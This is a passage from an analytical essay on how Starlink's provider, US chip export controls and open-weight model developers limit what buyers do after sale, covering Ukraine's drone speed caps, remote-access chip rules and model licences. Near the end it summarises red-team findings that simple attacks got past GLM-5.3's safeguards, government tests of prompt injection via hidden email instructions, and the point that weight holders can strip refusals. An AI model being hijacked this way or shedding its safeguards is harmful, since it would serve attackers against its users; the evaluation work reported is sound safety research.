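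An incident near Kherson the same month looks more like a shutdown, although SpaceX disputes it. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* summarises a July 2025 Reuters investigation. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in an area that included Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine, and the cut probably reached some Russian-held areas, including parts of the Donetsk region.

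Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* recounts that the shutdown cut Ukrainian troops' communications and their drones' connection, and that the encirclement failed. Musk reportedly gave the order because he feared that a Russian defeat would lead to nuclear escalation. SpaceX called Reuters' reporting inaccurate. All the accounts of the order come from unnamed people, but they agree on the place and on how SpaceX carried it out.

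Musk appears to have made both decisions himself. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic during the Kherson outage and got few explanations, according to the investigation as reprinted in Daily Asian Age (2025). Reuters could not determine whether anyone in the White House or the Pentagon discussed the outage with Musk afterwards.

SpaceX also tried to restrict what Starlink was used for. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. But Ukraine kept flying drones with Starlink, and by 2026 it had fitted terminals to strike drones and interceptors.

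### Shutting out Russian terminals, February 2026

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops got it by importing terminals through other countries and registering them to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At first they used it for internet access at the front and to relay video from drones. At the end of 2025 they began attaching terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. One Russian unit used video-guided drones to attack moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, a main Ukrainian supply route, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

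These drones were hard to stop. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that they flew low, resisted electronic jamming and had an operator controlling them in real time. Ukraine could not jam Starlink everywhere without disrupting its own army, so it asked SpaceX for help.

SpaceX's first measure, in place by 1 February 2026, automatically blocked terminals that moved as fast as a drone, according to EMPR.media's *Fedorov Announces Starlink Terminal Verification in Ukraine and Fight Against Russian Drones*. Ukrainian drones could keep flying because their terminals had access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments and armed forces.

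For the second measure, Ukraine's cabinet approved a "white list" of registered terminals, and SpaceX was to disconnect every other terminal in the country. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials updated the list once a day at first, so some newly registered users had to wait.

After the block, Russian troops complained of mass disruption to their connections, and a source in the Ukrainian General Staff said Russian assaults had declined along parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A Ukrainian adviser quoted in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* said that all Russian troop control had collapsed. The Russian complaints make the disruption fairly certain, but the fall in assaults is less certain because only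 the Ukrainian side reported it, within days of the block. The adviser also acknowledged that some Ukrainian units had trouble because they submitted their lists of privately bought terminals late.

Ukraine, a user of Starlink, gained the power to decide which terminals could connect on its territory, which normally belongs to the provider. SpaceX enforced Ukraine's list of approved terminals. Russia could not get service just by having a terminal, whereas anyone with a GPS receiver can use GPS.

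### The speed caps of October 2026

Eight months later, a speed limit affected Ukraine's own drones. On the morning of 14 October, they began losing their Starshield connections above 160 kilometres an hour. According to Meduza, the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, then rose again the day after.

The caps followed a quarrel about Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, American negotiators told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by the continuing attacks. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, gives this background and cites sources who said the White House had sent the Defense Department a message that the service needed to be slowed.

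Two other reports, however, attributed the order to Musk: the Wall Street Journal's *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* (Ward, Andrews and Dawsey, 2026) and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) collected the public statements.

| Who gave the account | Who ordered the October caps |
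|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official, to Reuters | Someone in the White House |
| Sources of Ward and colleagues | Musk; one source said he had discussed it with Trump beforehand |
| Sources of CBS News | Musk |
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president |
| President Trump | Not Trump, who also doubted that it was Musk |
| Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, secretaries of state and defense | Nobody in the administration |

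The two main accounts may be partly compatible, since Musk could have given the technical order after someone in the White House asked for it or let him know it would be welcome. Ward and colleagues add that SpaceX staff called the White House during the uproar to agree to say that the two had coordinated in advance. SpaceX might have done this because there had been no coordination and it wanted protection, or because there had been and officials were disowning it. Carter (2026) reported in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute* that Hegseth gave another explanation, Starshield's "terms of service".

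It was also unclear when the caps ended. On 22 October Trump said that Musk "put it back", but the next day an adviser to President Zelensky said he had seen no sign of this. Hallas (2026), in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*, reported on 24 October that the service was working normally again. Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that by 12 November Zelensky was saying the limits had returned.

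Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* that, according to two military sources, by late November the speed cap applied only over Russian-occupied Ukrainian land. The sources also reported very high drone losses on some missions and said the army had cancelled others. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions* reports Ukraine's claim that every mission was failing and SpaceX's denial that it had changed anything. The claim of total failure is hard to reconcile with the military sources' account, but SpaceX's denial is also hard to believe given so many separate complaints about the same threshold.

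### Speed and place as stand-ins for purpose

SpaceX can see where a terminal is, how fast it is moving and which account it belongs to. An engineer told Euromaidan Press, in *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, that the company knows exactly where its terminals are and could shut down Russian accounts. But SpaceX cannot easily see what a connection is used for, because users can encrypt their data and a drone's video feed looks much like any other stream.

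SpaceX therefore has to guess at purpose from what it can observe. Something moving at 200 kilometres an hour near a front line is probably a drone, but its speed does not show whether it is attacking or defending. The October caps stopped strike drones such as the FP-2, which carries up to 200 kilograms of explosives and other payload as far as 700 kilometres. They also slowed the interceptors that Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian attack drones. Location improves the guess, because drones over occupied territory are more often heading for a Russian depot, radar or launch site. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Zelensky as saying that even there, the cap keeps interceptors from catching jet-powered Russian drones.

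A speed cap counts as a block under the yardstick. Ukraine badly wanted the flights the cap ruled out but kept the service anyway, which implies that it valued Starlink's remaining uses far more than any alternative it could get quickly. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) already discussed the search for alternatives two days after the first cap. But Ukraine could not wait nearly as long for one as Europe had waited for Galileo.

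If the caps were a response to the refinery attacks, they were also an attempt to direct how Ukraine fought. Zelensky said Ukraine had sought American approval and more than $1 billion in funding to use Starlink over Russia, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. This suggests that the refinery strikes did not rely on Starlink. If so, a cap inside Ukraine would have put pressure on Kyiv by making other operations fail. This pressure also had drawbacks for the United States and SpaceX. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an inquiry, and every other government that depends on Starshield could see what had happened.

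### What the contracts changed

In 2022 much of Ukraine's Starlink service depended on donations and on arrangements with SpaceX, and Musk could refuse a request without breaking a promise to the US government. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. It has since spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield and bought satellites of its own. In October 2026 Musk said that the US government decided the limits of the Starshield systems because it owned and controlled them.

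Government contracts should have made it harder for Musk to act alone. If Reuters' sources are right, the contracts did so, but they also let the White House restrict an ally's weapons without announcing a policy. If the Wall Street Journal's and CBS's sources are right, Musk could still limit the service after the contracts had supposedly moved that decision to Washington. The contracts did not protect Ukraine in either case, because its access depended on an agreement with the US government. A Ukrainian diplomat said that Kyiv urgently wanted talks on a new agreement (*Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

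By early December, officials disagreed about which service Ukraine had. Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue with Starshield. Rubio said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026). If he was right, Ukrainian forces had been flying drones for months on a service whose terms nobody had settled.

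## AI chips: export controls and the use of chips after sale

SpaceX can slow down a Starlink terminal because the terminal only works through SpaceX's satellites. An AI chip running in a data centre works without any involvement from its maker. The company that designed the chip, and the government with authority over that company, can therefore control who gets it more easily than they can control what it computes. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

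### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI accelerators but does not make them. It sends its designs to a fabricator, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The machines for the most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data a processor is working on and delivers it quickly. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

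Akimitsu measures concentration at most of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The table's design score and its last column follow from those figures.

| Step | Suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | One firm has about 86% | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| Leading-edge lithography machines | One firm | 10,000 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
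| Advanced packaging | One firm has about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud platforms, which buy the chips | Several firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu argues that the danger at these steps is losing the input altogether, not paying more for it. If packaging makes up 5 percent of an accelerator's cost, doubling the price of packaging makes the accelerator 5 percent more expensive, but if the packaging firm stops supplying, the accelerator cannot be made.

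Several of the most important suppliers are outside the United States. American law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to items made abroad with American technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that this rule still applies to advanced chips worldwide.

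China controls other inputs. By Akimitsu's figures, it produces almost all the world's gallium and dominates rare earth processing. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks this gives Beijing a lot of leverage in talks with Washington before their trade truce ends on 10 January.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Control over computing power is more dispersed than control over chipmaking, as the cloud score suggests. The owner of a data centre is often not the company using it. In June 2026, data centres that companies had built for themselves made up 48 percent of live capacity in the United States but 16 percent in South-East Asia. The rest of the capacity there belonged to operators that rent out space. According to Garcia Herrero, American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators in the region. Two operators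 linked to China, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the top ten's capacity.

Even someone who knows where a data centre is may not know who uses it, and there is no public count of how much of this capacity serves Chinese firms. Garcia Herrero estimates the share in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32 percent based on known owners and tenants, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

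Chinese companies have come to depend on such arrangements. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32 percent by 2027. South-East Asia meets about two-thirds of the overseas demand, so the region would supply roughly 15 percent of all the computing power China uses.

### The power to refuse a sale

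The United States can refuse to let China buy its best chips, or allow sales of weaker ones on conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy for some chips by having officials review each licence application case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse it. This opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

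Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must also check its own customers, to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

That last condition shows the limit of the seller's control. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model for an army. Boulton and Watt had a counter on their engines, but Nvidia normally receives no record of what a chip does after sale. A licence can forbid a military use, but officials have to rely on inspections, informants or the buyer's honesty to detect one. In the yardstick's terms, p is close to zero for most of what a sold chip does.

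### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Refusing a sale does not always keep chips out of a country either. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on financing documents. The documents describe a contract signed in August, under which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, would rent 32 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which require a licence for sale to China.

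The servers belonged to a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that business got them. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no relationship with the servers' owner. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

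The rent was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million a server. Bloomberg put this at roughly 350 percent above the going American rate, which implies a normal price of around $450,000. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot got the chips despite export controls, but the controls more than quadrupled what it paid. The deal was small. The 32 servers would normally hold 256 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands.

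Renting chips abroad was easier. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese firms until November. The chips stayed in a country where they were allowed, and only the instructions and results crossed the border. The US government now disputes part of this account. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

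### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, or whose parent is. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, or whose parents are.

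The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

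Several details of the rule extend American power beyond the first sale:

- A licence may be needed if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones, even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase.
- Data centres that share work as a single system count together.
- Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
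- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

Unlike patent rights, which end with the first sale, export controls can follow a chip from owner to owner.

American officials enforcing the rule cannot see who is logged in to a data centre in Johor, but its operator usually knows who pays the bills. The rule makes the operator responsible for finding out who is using the chips, under threat of losing future supplies. For an operator that expects to keep buying from Nvidia, that would be a much greater loss than the rent from one tenant. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Two days after the announcement, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must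 comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the Malaysian government was telling its data centres to comply.

A Chinese developer could still deceive an operator by renting through a front company, and the exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the forbidden use. The rule's main distinction by purpose is its exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. An operator would have trouble policing this exemption, because a company could rent chips for a recommendation system and use them to train a chatbot.

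The first effects came within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the company expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of the usual six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot may still find providers that obtain a licence or ignore the rule.

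### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting whether anyone has smuggled or diverted them after a sale. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits and signals from the chip itself.

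The second method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip licensed for Johor could easily answer a server in Singapore that fast. A reply from Qingyang, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Smugglers cannot make a chip seem nearer by delaying its reply, since a delay only makes it seem farther away.

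The method has limits even when it works. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the check needs servers nearby. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could use another device in Johor to respond in the chip's place. Disconnecting the chip would reveal that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. The requirement would also do little about chips already in China. Most importantly, a location check does not detect remote use, so a chip in Johor would pass even while training a model for a company in Beijing.

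The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. Since the checks use ordinary networking and cryptography, the industry's objection is probably more about cost, reliability and lost sales than feasibility.

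Buyers worry that a chip that reports its location to a foreign company may also contain a way to spy on them or switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The bill requires only location verification, but buyers cannot easily confirm that a chip does nothing more. This gives them another reason to look for a substitute.

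Rehman, who has no legal training, argues by contrast that the bill is too weak, because operators who know when an audit is due can move smuggled chips in or out beforehand. Rehman therefore recommends inspections at random times.

The bill's chances improved in December, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The group also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators released the text of the defence bill on 8 December with both acts included, but the two chambers still had to vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk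 försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

### Slower developers or faster substitutes

Supporters of the controls argue that they have slowed Chinese developers, critics argue that they have pushed China to make its own chips sooner, and there is some evidence for both claims.

The price Moonshot reportedly paid in Qingyang and its expected delays fit the first view. Another developer, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' sources, the new rule could push the release into 2027. One of them attributed the delay so far partly to American companies' measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), so chip controls do not explain all of it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise blames both chip controls and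 the measures against distillation.

Chinese chips are also still a poor substitute. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. A developer would need about 220 to 400 of them to match 100 H100s, and that many chips would use more electricity and be harder to connect. The Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC has limited capacity, and AI developers compete for it with makers of phones and cars.

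The case for the second view begins with these substitutes, which have a captive market. Every refused sale gives a Chinese developer a reason to buy from Huawei. British industrialists similarly feared that machinery bans would create foreign rivals. Beijing wants to rely less on American chips anyway. Developers have also learned to get more from smaller models. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

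It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022 and developers everywhere want cheaper models. The controls on chips encourage substitutes, but the controls on lithography machines hinder them, because SMIC struggles to make advanced chips in quantity without ASML's best machines. So far the evidence for a slowdown is stronger, though much of it comes from unnamed sources in the weeks after the rule took effect. The critics could still turn out to be right over a longer period, since BeiDou would also have looked like a weak answer to GPS in its first decade.

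### Training and inference

Export controls limit training more than inference. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of chips and runs them together for weeks or months. Inference is easier to divide, because one group of chips can answer one user's request while another group in another country answers the next. Slower chips can also run inference if there are enough of them. A developer could in principle serve its customers from many separate data centres, each under the threshold of about 760 H100s, although the rule would count them together if they balanced their work as one system.

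Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot was mainly interested in using the data centers for inference but also asked about training. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mostly training capacity under the new rule.

Inference and training use the same chips, so a developer can protect one by cutting the other. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for inference and 40 for training, and then loses the 23 units it rents abroad. If it keeps serving its customers as before, it has 17 units left for training, and a training run that used to take six months takes about 14. If it cuts both activities by the same proportion, the run takes just under eight months, but customers get 23 percent less computing power. A developer that rents less than a quarter of its computing power abroad could therefore face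 a delay as long as the one Moonshot fears if it puts its existing customers first.

Using AI requires inference. A shortage of chips can make inference slower or more expensive, but chip controls do not determine what inference is used for. Suppose a hospital in Chengdu uses a Chinese model to summarise patients' records and schedule operations. American controls might raise the hospital's bill or leave it with an older model, but they could not block one of those tasks while allowing the other.

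## Open-weight models and distillation: what the developer keeps after release

Unlike a chip exporter, which can choose who gets its chips, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose its users, because anyone can download the weights, copy them and pass them on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control who has access, improve the safeguards on copies people already have, or withdraw the model. Users benefit because they can keep their data on their own servers and the developer can't alter or discontinue the version they rely on.

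The developer still keeps what it would need to make the model again. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. The developer can also withhold the weights of its next model. Records from the research group Epoch AI show that Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model in July 2025 but two months later offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a hosted model.

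### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described in a paper how they had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. Some worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Reuters reported on the paper that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024).

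Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its terms. It also played down the case, saying that the model was old and that China was investing heavily in its own AI. But Meta could not have cut the researchers off, because they had their own copy. By this yardstick, they had almost nothing to lose by disobeying. The case came to light only because they wrote about it.

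Days after the report, Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Its ban on military use had probably held back mainly the military users it was least worried about, because American contractors have lawyers and reputations to protect and likely took the ban more seriously than the Chinese army did.

Some developers have since dropped such terms. DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024, also ruled out military use, but Epoch AI classes V3.2, released a year later, as unrestricted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. By contrast, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3 in July. However, Forkast points out that people can run the weights on machines with no outside connection, where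 Moonshot could not see a breach.

### What a developer can leave out

A developer decides what a model learns before release, and every copy carries the result. In October, Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training material and from the simulated tasks it practised on. Moonshot aimed to leave general programming skills intact.

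Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

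Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over the old one. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer that wants a model to program well will find it hard to avoid making it fairly good at hacking.

Other developers' releases limit what such restraint can achieve. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on risks to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Someone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking can download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing weights that could do more than existing freely available models, and by its own figures it succeeded.

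Z.ai relied on a delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security firms evaluated the model. The result did not satisfy Anthropic, a competitor, whose researchers tested the model's safeguards in simulated attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Stronger refusals would have helped only up to a point, because users who have the weights can remove the refusals. It is harder for users to add knowledge the model never learned, because they have to supply it themselves.

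Governments can also intervene at this stage. InternetUA reports that, the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict automated tools for finding software flaws. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Political slant and security

Training also shapes the opinions a model expresses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship and found it highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested it only in English before giving it to Chinese-speaking customers could easily have missed the censorship.

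Evidence conflicts on whether such a slant survives when someone else adapts the model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes researchers who asked one of DeepSeek's open models about Uyghur detention camps. It replied that there was no evidence the camps existed, while a model that developers had derived from it replied that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official line.

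Both findings could be right if new training changes a model's answers only on the subjects it covers. The original developer's influence would then last on any subject that nobody thought to check. Although people still choose what to ask, this influence over the answers they get is as close as the developer of an open-weight model comes to directing use.

CAISI also tests whether attackers can hijack a model while it works for a user, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American hosted ones. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones.

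GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks to build an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it credited GLM-5.2 where the model did well, which makes its criticisms more believable.

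### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones take an open model's score and count the time since a hosted model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so a figure from release day understates the typical gap.

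Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model had not been significantly better. Since scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a hosted one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and requiring a strictly higher score adds two months to the average lag.

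Mozilla compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for hosted models. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best hosted model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and with simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier, and on the networks, about as well as those released nearly seven months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies Epoch AI's index to the later GLM-5.3.

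| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
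| Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A model that is only months behind the best ones can be much less capable when the best are improving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models achieved it for 20 on average.

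The true gap is probably larger than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 41.7 percent on CAISI's unpublished programming test, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Companies also hold back some of their best models, which comparisons of public releases can't include.

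The estimated lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024), which would make that model level with GPT-4o (May 2024). By SemiAnalysis's measure, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December.

### What a smaller gap does to restrictions

A user who leaves a hosted model would often turn to the best open-weight model, so a shorter lag raises s in the yardstick. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the best hosted model is worth 100 to a user and that new models have been adding 2.5 a month. An open model eight months behind is then worth 80, and one four months behind is worth 90. Halving the lag therefore halves the value above which a blocked use will make the user leave, from 20 to 10. If the provider detects half of all breaches, the value above which the user will break a rule also halves, from 10 to 5.

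Lower prices can narrow the difference further. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

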